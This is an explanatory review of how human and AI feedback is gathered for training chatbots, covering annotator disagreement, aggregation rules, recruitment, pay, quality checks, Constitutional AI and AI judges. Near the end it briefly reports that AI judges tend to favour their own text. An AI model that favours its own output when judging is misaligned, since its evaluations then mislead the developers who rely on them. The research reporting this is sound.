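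Their second reason draws on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. A *standpoint* is a set of concepts and skills that people develop by reflecting together on a form of oppression and resisting it. Members of the oppressed group are more likely to have it, but membership alone doesn't provide it, and outsiders can sometimes acquire it. So a developer who wants better labels for hate speech can't rely only on recruiting more annotators from the targeted group. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups. This is more demanding than selecting annotators by demographic group, but the developer still has to decide which organisations understand the problem, and those organisations may disagree.

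A sceptic can accept all four reasons and still reply that much actual disagreement is error or carelessness. Suppose 100 annotators judge a reply about ibuprofen. Five are nurses who reject it because it is dangerous. Ten others aren't paying attention, and five of them happen to reject it too. Everyone else accepts it. A majority vote discards the nurses' knowledge, but a rule that preserves all ten rejections also keeps the five accidental ones, because the two kinds look the same in the recorded clicks.

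Fazelpour and Fleisher agree that not every minority view should be kept, and they suggest asking annotators for their reasons. A developer can then give less weight to a judgement backed by no evidence or a bad argument, and more weight to a conclusion that several people reach from different evidence. A developer who read ten short explanations would probably identify most of the nurses, and could limit the extra work by asking for reasons only on items where annotators disagree.

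Fleisig and colleagues describe another check, including a few control items so clear that the researchers are willing to assume no reasonable person could disagree. An annotator who fails these is probably careless, while one who passes them but disagrees with others elsewhere probably isn't. This avoids the usual problem with gold labels as long as the designers choose only items that really are clear. The ibuprofen pair wouldn't qualify, because a designer who shares the common misconception might think its answer obvious.

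### Rules that keep dissent

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates the range of scores that different annotators or instructions might give each reply, instead of a single score. A reply that everyone finds mediocre and a reply that half love and half hate could have the same average, but the second would have a much wider range.

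They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on the combined data without saying which instruction each label came from. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They also checked how often the models agreed with annotators about which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

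| Reward model | Labels used | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the standard one when the researchers used its average score, and better only when they used a score near the bottom of each reply's range. Using the low score in effect gives a veto to the annotators who object most strongly. This makes sense for instructions on making weapons, but for a best man's speech it might rule out any joke that a few people dislike. Careless clicking also widens the range, so a reply can be marked down because of noise. The researchers tested only the scoring of replies, so the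 figures don't show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

Jury learning keeps track of individual annotators. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a system on ratings of how toxic online comments are, from 0 to 4. A moderator specifies a jury of 12, such as six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description from the annotators in the dataset and predicts how each juror would rate a comment. It then averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages.

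Jury learning's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard system that makes one prediction for everyone. It reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators. A version that used annotators' demographic groups but did not identify individuals had an error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling annotators as individuals, which fits the evidence that demographic groups explain only part of disagreement.

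Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. On average, these juries changed the verdict on 13.6% of comments compared with the standard system. Annotators had disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed (46.4%) than about the rest (37.2%). Munir and colleagues conclude from this study that "truth" depends on who has a seat at the table. The study does show that verdicts depend on who is on the jury, but it doesn't establish whether the new verdicts were better. Nor do the moderators' own aims, which were mostly diversity and including the targets of the comments.

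The method has drawbacks, which Gordon and colleagues discuss. It needs personal information about annotators, which someone might extract, and a moderator can choose a prejudiced jury as easily as a fair one. A platform could also blame its jury for decisions that are the platform's own responsibility. Small groups are another problem because the data may include few of their members. Of the 11,262 people who rated the comments used to test the system, only 54 were conservative Hispanic men. The jurors also never see the comment, so a juror whose predicted vote is wrong cannot correct it.

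Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a rule in 2017 that can favour a minority when there is a correct answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. Suppose ten annotators say whether the cheerful ibuprofen reply is safe. Seven say yes and expect 10% of the group to say no. Three nurses say no but expect only 20% to agree with them, because they know how common the misconception is. On average, the annotators predict that 13% will say no, but 30% do, so the rule selects "no".

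The rule works here because the nurses know something about ibuprofen and about their colleagues' ignorance of it. But three people who believed a false rumour, and knew that few others had heard it, could produce the same numbers. The rule also requires two questions per item and doesn't suit matters of taste, since disliking a joke isn't more correct just because more people dislike it than expected.

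Deliberation lets the nurse tell her colleagues about the interaction. They may then change their minds, turning a two-to-one vote for the wrong reply into a unanimous vote for the right one. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe an evaluator who notices a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with a model's output. If she works alone, her answer looks like an outlier. Munir and colleagues report that annotators labelling hate speech in conflict zones disagreed up to 71% of the time, and say that only deliberation among local experts can resolve such disagreement. "Only" seems too strong, since better instructions or written reasons might also help.

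If three people each spend three minutes on an item, a ten-minute discussion raises the total working time from nine minutes to 39. Discussion also removes the independence that majority voting relies on, and a confident speaker may persuade the others to accept a mistake. Fazelpour and Fleisher report that socially similar groups are especially likely to suppress dissent. They suggest limiting who hears from whom, or passing on people's justifications without holding a full discussion. A developer could, for example, show the nurse's written reason to her colleagues only when their votes split, without telling them who wrote it or how many people agreed.

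### Does keeping dissent improve models?

A model's score depends on whose judgements the test uses. According to Fleisig and colleagues, most research that preserves disagreement during training still evaluates the resulting models against averaged labels. A model that accurately represents what 30% of people think gets no credit for this on such a test and may score lower. Gordon and colleagues cite a system for detecting toxic comments that scored 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The same system scored 0.73 when researchers properly accounted for labels from outside the majority.

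Jury learning predicted even averaged labels better than the standard system did. On 550 comments, each rated by ten people, its error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard system. Gordon and colleagues attribute the gain to the model having information about which ten people rated each comment. A developer who wants to predict the opinion of strangers wouldn't have that information.

Recent results are mixed. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe a 2024 reward-modelling method by Poddar and colleagues that infers the type of user, and report that it outperformed earlier approaches by 10–25%. In their own 2025 study, they tried to settle ambiguous items by combining the two ratings and two comparisons for each. Agreement over the whole dataset hardly changed. On the ambiguous items, it improved from strong disagreement to roughly what random answers would give, so the extra labels did not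 reveal a hidden consensus. They thought combining the labels would have a similar effect to discarding those items. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unknown whether discarding inconsistent annotators instead helps.

A chatbot normally gives one reply, however many opinions its reward model represents. Fleisig and colleagues say that researchers have no good measure of that single output except its similarity to the majority's label. The reply could mention the disagreement. Fazelpour and Fleisher think this should depend on how well supported the competing views are. Equally justified views would get equal space, and outliers would get much less where there is a justified consensus. A chatbot writing a best man's speech could therefore warn the user that some guests may dislike the joke about the stammer. For the question about ibuprofen, it should give the warning about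 blood pressure without adding that seven annotators out of ten thought it unnecessary.

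## Who is asked, and how do pay and supervision shape the answers?

No aggregation rule can recover the judgement of someone the developer never asked. Before the nurse sees her first pair of replies, she must find a platform that offers the work, pass the company's tests, have a suitable device, read the language of the task and live in a country where the company hires. Once she has the job, what she does to keep it can change which reply she chooses.

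### How the pool narrows

The recruitment platform limits who can be asked. Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, supplied the participants for the PRISM preference dataset. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) report in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that Prolific's workers outside the UK and US are heavily concentrated in Europe and North America. To counter this, they ran separate studies in 33 countries, with a quota for each region. Their 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries but were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Participants also had to work in English, and people who know English well enough to converse with a chatbot may be quite unlike others in their communities.

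Equipment also excludes people. According to Munir and colleagues, about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, though the figure depends on who counts as a potential contributor, and most annotation tasks don't work on one. They also describe women who annotate in secret on cheap hardware because of expectations at home. Munir's team blames the platforms' rules and designs for excluding people outside rich Western countries, whom researchers often call "hard to reach". They say that existing community networks, such as WhatsApp groups, attract more engagement and trust.

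Screening tests narrow the pool again. OpenAI selected the InstructGPT annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the philosophers Kristian González Barman, Simon Lohse and Henk de Regt reprint the results of a voluntary survey of these annotators. Of those who replied, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, but about 74% were under 35, nobody was over 64, and 89% had a university degree. The percentages fit only 18 or 19 replies from a team of about 40, so one person could shift a figure by five points. The philosophers also describe the team as almost half American and a third Filipino, which contradicts the survey results they reprint.

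Some researchers have deliberately recruited a broader range of annotators. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected judgements of whether chatbot conversations were safe. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) published Community Alignment, a preference dataset with annotators from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The table compares these collections with the data Anthropic released in 2022.

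| Collection | Annotators | Where they came from | Material | People judging each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | Not balanced by group | 169,352 comparisons, all in English | 1 |
| DICES, larger set | 173 | US and India | 990 conversations | 60–70 |
| DICES, smaller set | 123 | US | 350 conversations | 123, or 104 after removals |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations, 99% in English | 1 |
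| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Five countries | 233,319 comparisons, 66% not in English | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

No collection is best in every respect. PRISM covers the most countries, but usually only one person judged each conversation, so it is hard to tell differences between people from differences between conversations. DICES covers fewer countries but had many people rate each conversation. Most annotation projects use three to five people per item, which is too few to compare groups.

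### What the broad collections found

For the smaller DICES set, Aroyo's team recruited annotators across 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. Each annotator judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and marked whether the last reply contained problems such as harmful content, unfair bias or misinformation. After the removals, 104 annotators remained, or about nine per combination.

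The researchers then measured how much annotators in each ethnic group agreed with one another. Latino annotators agreed significantly more than the other groups on a standard measure of agreement between raters. On two measures of how far votes cluster on one answer, white annotators agreed most and multiracial annotators least. Removing annotators for disagreeing could therefore affect some groups more than others, and which groups are affected could depend on the measure used.

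Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how the choice of annotators affects which of 21 models ranks highest. Compared with the overall ranking, one model placed seven positions lower among participants in Asia, and another placed seven positions higher among those in Africa. But samples of 100 people were noisy enough to change the order of the top ten, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

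They also tested how one group's choice of model affects everyone else. From a sample designed to represent the US population, they repeatedly drew a group, found the model it rated highest, and checked how well that model suited the whole sample. Groups of ten made worse choices for the population than groups of 100, and groups of 100 men made worse choices than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better than representative groups when the researchers averaged over everyone, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

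When US participants saw replies from up to four models, they preferred even the most popular model's reply at most 45% of the time. These experiments tested choices between existing models, and models trained on each group's preferences might differ from one another more or less than these did.

Recruiting more varied annotators achieves little if the replies they compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, a religious annotator's choices cannot show that she would have preferred a religious one.

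To see how often this happens, Zhang's team surveyed 15,000 people, separate from the Community Alignment annotators, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with several model-generated replies. The researchers had chosen some of these replies by hand to express opposing values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, or economic and physical security against self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The models' English answers nearly always favoured secular and self-expressive values, which matched the preferences of only 41% of participants.

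That figure probably overstates the mismatch. The survey also offered an ordinary reply from the model Llama, and the main analysis leaves out the cases where people chose it. An AI judge classified the models' replies, and it misclassified 9% to 20% of the test cases, depending on the language and the values involved.

A simple change to the prompt can make a model's replies more varied. When a developer asks a model for four replies separately, at least one expresses traditional values only 15% of the time. When Zhang's team asked for all four at once and told the model to represent diverse values, this rose to 60%. Models trained on these more varied replies could learn to favour any of the values tested, while models trained on ordinary replies mostly failed to. An AI model both supplied the preferences and judged the results in these training tests. The tests show that varied replies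 help a model learn a preference, but not that users would be happier with the outcome.

### How well do demographics predict a judgement?

A developer who recruits annotators by age, sex or race assumes that these groups judge differently, and on average they often do. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) describes 13,036 ratings, given by 262 people, of how offensive online comments were. It reports that Black annotators' ratings of the same comment were 0.29 points higher than white annotators', after adjusting for age and gender. Some age groups also differed. Women's and men's ratings were only 0.02 points apart, which could easily be chance.

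A reliable difference between averages can still reveal little about any one person. Suppose that two groups are the same size, that their average ratings are 0.29 points apart, and that ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point. The share of the variation that group membership explains is:

share explained = (0.29 / 2)² / [(0.29 / 2)² + 1²] = 0.02

Group membership would account for 2% of the variation in ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random member of the higher-rating group would rate higher than a random member of the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

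Attempts to predict individual judgements are consistent with this. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. It also cites a model of individual annotators that did not improve significantly when demographic groups were added. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) calls the results of using demographic information "mixed", citing three studies.

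Studies that do report an improvement may credit demographics with too much. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that some of them, including Gordon and colleagues' work on jury learning, showed that a system predicts better with demographic information than with the text alone, but didn't test a system given annotators' IDs and nothing about their backgrounds. The demographic information may therefore have helped only by letting the system tell individuals apart. Identifying individuals doesn't always help either, since *Beyond Demographics* also cites a 2023 study in which it failed to beat predictions from the text.

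*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that people's response patterns to hate speech differed with personality as well as age, although these patterns don't directly show what people believe about hate speech.

In PRISM, participants' identities were linked to some of the topics they chose to discuss. After controlling for the kind of conversation the researchers had requested, 11% of the tested links between identity and topic were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older participants, for example, talked more about elections and travel. But people from different backgrounds also asked the same things. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants wrote the prompts in one cluster asking whether God exists.

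The value of demographic quotas depends on what the developer wants to know. A pollster needs them because small differences between groups can shift an average, but they are a poor way to find someone who knows about ibuprofen. A developer could learn that a nurse has seen patients harmed by the drug by asking about her work, but not from her age or ethnicity.

### Why might varied annotators know more?

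Like Fazelpour and Fleisher, González Barman and his co-authors argue that variety among the people asked improves knowledge as well as fairness. They draw on philosophers who study how groups learn. A company that asks only senior managers about its weaknesses will miss what other employees know. Comparing viewpoints also exposes assumptions that each side would overlook alone. González Barman and his co-authors say that social scientists and managers of retirement homes helped to identify questionable assumptions in the models used during the coronavirus pandemic. A person's position in society can affect what she notices, even in science. Primatologists, for example, explained social hierarchies mainly by the behaviour of males until more women entered the field.

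The philosophers, following Heather Douglas, argue that values enter whenever someone decides whether the evidence is strong enough. An annotator who rejects a reply because it *might* be dangerous, for example, has judged that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. This is their answer to a critic who might accept varied knowledge among annotators but object to varied moral values because values make findings less objective. Using only annotators who share the same values would hide such judgements without removing them. Douglas thinks that open discussion among people with different values can make a conclusion more trustworthy.

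This argument supports having annotators discuss their judgements more than it supports having them label alone. Primatologists could read and criticise one another's work, but annotators usually never see one another's answers, so even in a varied pool nobody has to respond to an objection. González Barman and his co-authors recognise this and suggest rounds in which annotators with different views discuss and revise their judgements. They also suggest that a varied panel write the instructions, because a group of similar people may overlook some harms.

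They doubt that representation should be the main aim. A panel that represents the world seems hardly possible, and someone would have to decide whether it should match the world's ages, classes, nationalities or ways of thinking. They think some viewpoints may not deserve a place, and they would exclude racist and sexist values from the instructions, with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a proposed boundary. They also ask whether developers should recruit extra people from groups underrepresented in the training text. They leave open who would settle these questions. They favour giving more weight to annotators with relevant expertise, which a purely proportional scheme would not allow.

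Coyne's distinction between diversity and representation matters in practice when a group is small. Suppose that 1% of a population stammers. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody who stammers (0.99¹⁰⁰). A developer who wants to learn how jokes about stammering affect people who stammer should therefore recruit more of them, perhaps 50 out of 100.

That sample would make a misleading poll unless the developer adjusted it. If 60% of the people who stammer object to the joke and 20% of the others do, the raw figure is 40%. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives the correct figure of about 20%:

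0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 20% = 20.4%

The developer can use the same 100 people for both purposes, provided it records who gave which answer, because it can't make the adjustment if it pools the answers anonymously.

### What do rejection and agreement scores reward?

Recruiting an annotator for her knowledge is wasted effort if she earns more by hiding it. Suppose a developer pays ten cents for each answer that matches its gold label and rejects the rest without pay. A nurse compares two replies about ibuprofen and believes the cautious one is better, but she thinks there is a 70% chance that the designers marked the cheerful one as correct. She can expect to earn three cents if she chooses the reply she believes is better and seven if she chooses the one she thinks they want.

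Future work may be worth more to the nurse than the seven cents. Suppose the platform offers new tasks only to people with an approval rate of at least 95%. Over 100 test items, she predicts all the gold labels correctly but thinks ten of them are wrong. Answering honestly would give her a rate of 90% and no new tasks, so to stay eligible she has to give at least five answers she believes are false. Paying for agreement with other annotators has the same problem, because she then does best by predicting what they will click. Paying by the item discourages her from looking anything up.

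None of this matters much if the developer only wants annotators to apply its own judgement, since their job is then to predict the designers' answer. It is damaging when the developer wants evidence, because the nurse is most likely to be overruled on the items where she knows something the developer doesn't.

It is harder to establish how often annotators respond to these incentives. Munir and colleagues address this question in *The Consensus Trap*, their 2026 review of research on annotation. They started with 30,897 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed them to 346, first by keyword, then by title and abstract, and finally by reading the full texts. Three researchers grouped the findings into themes. More than half of the final papers came from two conferences on how people use computers, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of conferences may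 favour Western and English-speaking research.

The "trap" in the title is the habit of treating disagreement as noise and then mistaking the agreement that remains for truth. Munir and colleagues think working conditions contribute to it. They say that workers in poorer countries practise "performative alignment", suppressing their own cultural knowledge and guessing what the requester wants because they fear not being paid.

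Annotators in several studies report that requesters frown on subjective answers, and that departing from the instructions leads to rejected work and platform-wide penalties. People who do the job are good informants about its rules, but we can't tell from their reports how many labels those rules change. Munir's team goes further and says that requesters manufacture consensus by refusing to pay for dissent. This is an interpretation, since annotators can also agree because a question is easy or the instructions are clear.

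The review cites some measured effects, but they concern other things. Matching tasks to people's memory and other mental abilities reportedly raised accuracy by 5–20%. Workers reportedly spend an extra 33% of their time, unpaid, on finding tasks and dealing with platforms. The review also cites a finding that volunteers were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on specialised material.

If accuracy means the share of correct answers, that last figure is possible only where paid workers were right no more than 53% of the time, since nobody can exceed 100%. Munir and colleagues attribute the difference to volunteers' motivation in one passage and to their direct experience of the subject in another. If the volunteers had both, the comparison can't show how lower pay or the threat of rejection affects answers. Two of the three works they cite for the motivation explanation have titles about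 visual dialogue and algorithmic discrimination, which don't obviously concern volunteers.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether pay leads experts to withhold what they know. Researchers could give experts the same items under two contracts, one paying a fixed sum and the other paying only for answers that match the gold labels, and include a few gold labels they knew to be wrong. If experts endorsed the wrong labels more often under the second contract, the difference would measure the size of that effect.

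### Outsourcing and confidentiality

Many annotators work for an outsourcing firm instead of a platform. An algorithm manages most platform workers, but outsourced workers have human supervisors, and a contractor stands between them and the developer. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, identified 17 such firms operating in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. The study covered both annotation and content moderation, in which people review what users post online.

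Academics and a campaign group worked with the African Content Moderators Union on the project. Union members shared what they knew about companies and helped write a questionnaire, which 81 workers completed. The workers described short contracts, wages below national averages, routine overwork and psychological stress. Pidoux's team says these patterns recur across companies and countries.

The union's members had worked inside the firms and could ask about things outsiders might miss, but they were also in dispute with some of these firms and designed the questionnaire partly to support their campaign. Eighty-one replies can show that such conditions exist in several places, but they can't give reliable rates for a whole continent. Several of the union's officers say they lost their jobs in retaliation for speaking out.

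Pidoux and colleagues also report that confidentiality clauses had isolated and silenced workers. Companies have ordinary reasons for these clauses, such as protecting users' data and unreleased products. But an annotator who can't discuss her work can't easily find out whether others have met the same bad instruction, and an outside researcher can't ask her whether her choices reflected what she believed. Confidentiality therefore makes any effects of supervision harder to measure.

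Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, is the firm whose working conditions have drawn the most attention. Pidoux and colleagues cite a *Time* magazine investigation that reported that Sama's workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour for classifying disturbing text used to train ChatGPT's systems. They also cite Fairwork, a project that assesses working conditions, which described "a broader culture of fear" at the company. In response to Fairwork's findings, Sama said it was committed to improvement. The Kenyan workers were labelling harmful content, so their case doesn't show what people who compare chatbot replies usually earn.

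Pay for preference work varies widely. PRISM's participants received £9 an hour. For Community Alignment, Zhang's team hired annotators through a data-labelling platform that paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. These rates may attract people with specialist qualifications, but education is only a rough sign of whether someone can answer a particular question. For example, an annotator with a doctorate in history would earn more, but the doctorate wouldn't help her judge advice about blood pressure tablets.

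### Why do employers check at all?

Without checks, an annotator can earn as much by clicking at random as by working carefully. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found noise in more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets, and experiments in which models trained on noisier labels performed worse. Some of that noise may be honest disagreement, but annotators are sometimes careless. Aroyo's team removed 19 of the 123 annotators from the smaller DICES set for poor work. Some had finished suspiciously fast, and others had given every conversation the same label.

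The 19 were easy to spot because everyone had judged the same 350 conversations. Preference projects usually can't do this, and a single unexpected click proves nothing, since people may honestly prefer different replies. Liu's team modelled the problem by assuming that an annotator judges a fraction η of her items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If a proportion p of careful annotators would choose reply A, and an expert chooses A with probability p_e, then:

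P(annotator and expert agree) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

When a pair is a close call, the two brackets are close to zero, so careful and careless annotators agree with the expert about equally often. The figures below were calculated with the formula for an annotator who is always careful and one who is careful half the time. The last column gives an estimate of how many items an employer must check to tell them apart with a 5% risk of each kind of mistake.

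| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful half the time | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, close calls (60% choose A) | 52% | 51% | About 27,000 |
| Expert, clear cases (95% choose A) | 91% | 70% | About 40 |
| Same pair shown twice | 95% | 73% | About 25 |

Real datasets mix close calls with clear cases. Using estimated preferences from four datasets, Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal expert check would need roughly 100 to 500 items per annotator for three of them. The fourth had clearer pairs and needed far fewer. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, checking a week of her work at the rate for those three would mean paying an expert to redo roughly 10 to 50 percent of it, and someone would then have to check the expert.

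The last row suggests that showing an annotator some pairs twice is more efficient, assuming that a careful person repeats her answer 95% of the time. This check compares the nurse only with herself, so it doesn't penalise her for disagreeing with the designers. Liu and colleagues recommend it for this reason, and it needs no expert.

Liu's team then studies how to base pay on the results of the checks, using a standard economic model in which an employer can't directly observe a worker's effort. One contract offers a single bonus for passing a threshold, and another raises pay steadily with the share of checks passed. Both leave the employer worse off than if it could observe effort, but this gap shrinks faster under the second contract as the number of checks grows. In the model, going from 100 to 400 checks reduces the gap to about a quarter of its size under the second contract and to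 a little under half under the first. These are mathematical results, and the team didn't test the contracts on workers.

The model also assumes that careless people choose at random. A real annotator may instead save effort by always picking the longer reply, and would then pass every repeated item without reading any of them. A bonus for consistency could even lead people to do this, since a simple rule is easier to repeat than a judgement about a close call. Paying for agreement with gold labels carries a different risk, because it may reward annotators for guessing the employer's opinion.

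Zhang's team avoided some of both problems. They paid Community Alignment annotators a fixed hourly rate, so no particular choice earned them more. All annotators went through a training phase and attention tests. They also explained their choice on 44% of comparisons, and staff audited these explanations. A person who always picks the longer reply has to give reasons, and an auditor may notice when they have nothing to do with the text. The nurse's reason for rejecting the cheerful reply would show an auditor that she had been paying attention, even if the auditor preferred that reply.

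## What changes when AI models supply the judgements?

A developer who finds annotators too expensive to hire and check can have a language model compare the replies instead. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that labels from a model, usually called AI feedback, cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers use AI feedback either to replace human labels or to add to them. Human annotators may then have no part in the comparison, or they may have a different job, such as checking the model's verdicts or writing the criteria it applies.

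### How a model compares two replies

Anthropic published the first version of the method in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless chatbot without any human labels for harm, so they wrote 16 principles in plain English and had a model apply them. One principle asks for the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Each comparison has four steps:

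1. The chatbot writes two replies to a prompt meant to provoke something harmful.
2. The software picks one of the 16 principles at random.
3. It gives a second model, the feedback model, the conversation, the principle and the two replies, marked A and B.
4. It records the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" as its answer, scaled so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the feedback model compares the ibuprofen replies and assigns a probability of 0.06 to "A", 0.02 to "B" and the rest to other words. The label is then 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and the reward model's loss is:

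loss = −0.75 log P(A over B) − 0.25 log P(B over A)

If the label gives response A a 75% chance of being better, the training loss is lowest when the reward model also gives A a 75% chance, which means a score gap of 1.10. Unlike a single click, the label includes a degree of confidence, but the researchers decide how much that confidence counts. When they had the feedback model write out its reasoning first, its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. With that limit, a near-certain verdict for A would produce a score gap of only 0.41.

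AI feedback replaced only some of the human labels. The reward model's training data included 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by humans.

The method also let the researchers correct a model's behaviour by changing the principles instead of collecting new labels. Crowdworkers had rewarded an earlier model for evasive replies to harmful requests, but the researchers wanted models to explain their objections. Crowdworkers who compared the finished models judged those trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels. However, the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so the models succeeded partly by meeting the researchers' new standard.

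### The 2023 comparison with human feedback

Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared AI labels with human labels. Because the order of the replies can affect a model's choice, they asked the model about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If reply A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.65. They then trained one set of models on AI labels and another on human labels, and had people judge both sets against a baseline model trained on neither.

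| What people judged | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two kinds of model directly.

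The AI labels matched human preferences on 78% of the pairs of summaries, and the researchers noted that people agree with each other on 73–77%. But they had tested the model only on pairs where the human annotator was very confident, which are probably easier. On helpfulness, the AI labels matched human preferences on at most 69% of the pairs. So the assistants trained on the two sets of labels were about equally popular, even though the labels differed on nearly a third of the pairs. Many of the differences may have averaged out. A test of overall popularity also can't show whether knowledge that only a few annotators had was lost. If the nurse's knowledge affected one comparison in a hundred, losing it would change the result by at most one percentage point. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

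### Whose judgement does the model apply?

Bai and colleagues argue that written principles make training more transparent, because nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. This is an advantage, since a critic can read a principle and object to it, but a person or a model still has to interpret the principle.

Coyne thinks the designers extend their own judgement by choosing the principles, and the model supplies evidence about what the words mean. That evidence comes from the text the model learned from, and may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or both. Coyne also thinks these principles, unlike a bare instruction to avoid harm, are specific enough to encode some of the designers' preferences. But not all of them are that specific. "Wise, ethical, polite and friendly" rules out very little, so much of the decision depends on how the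 model interprets it.

Nobody asked the people whose writing shaped that reading how a chatbot should behave. They resemble the man in Fricker's example who tells a companion that he forgot the sun cream while his friend listens from upstairs. A nurse who warned patients about ibuprofen on a forum was an informant for them, but she is only a source of information for a developer who trains a model on her post. Coyne leaves open whether the model's contribution could sometimes amount to authority. That seems unlikely under his conditions, since the writers are not a representative group and the developer hasn't agreed to be bound by them. Collective Constitutional AI took its principles from the public, but it too left a model to apply them.

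The feedback model may have learned from earlier annotators too. When Bai and colleagues had it reason before answering, they used a model already trained on human judgements of helpfulness. If a nurse's clicks helped teach such a model to favour warnings, a developer who doubts one of its verdicts can have the model write a reason, but that reason won't be the nurse's, and the developer can't ask her whether she would want a warning in this case.

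A model's judgement could still be better than an annotator's. Medical texts describe the interaction between ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets in detail, so a capable model may well choose the cautious reply when two out of three crowdworkers would not. A model is less likely to help when the relevant knowledge is recent, local or unwritten.

### How closely do AI judges agree with people?

Developers also use models, called AI judges, to evaluate finished chatbots. These judges are far more capable than they were in 2023, but their agreement with people still depends heavily on the task. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had a judge and six people decide whether 90 replies broke a stated rule. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge suggestions for improving user interfaces. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge and 288 people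 compared arguments.

| Material | Judge's agreement with people | People's agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking replies | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) |
| Interface suggestions | Kappa 0.48 with the majority | Kappa 0.72 |
| Arguments | 72.0% with the majority | 56.0% |

The AI judge of arguments seems to do better than people, but this is partly because it was compared with a majority vote, which smooths out individual differences, while the 56% is for pairs of individuals. In a fairer test, the researchers left out one person at a time and checked whether that person or the judge agreed better with everyone else. The judge did at least as well as the excluded person 84% of the time.

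Other results are worse. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that the majority verdict of three models matched that of three experts 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. One of the models, Claude 4 Sonnet, matched the experts only half the time. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), model judges also tend to favour their own text.

People and AI judges can favour the same option on average but differ in how varied their judgements are. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, with stories by ordinary models. People preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time, with a good deal of disagreement, while the AI judge preferred them 98.3% of the time.

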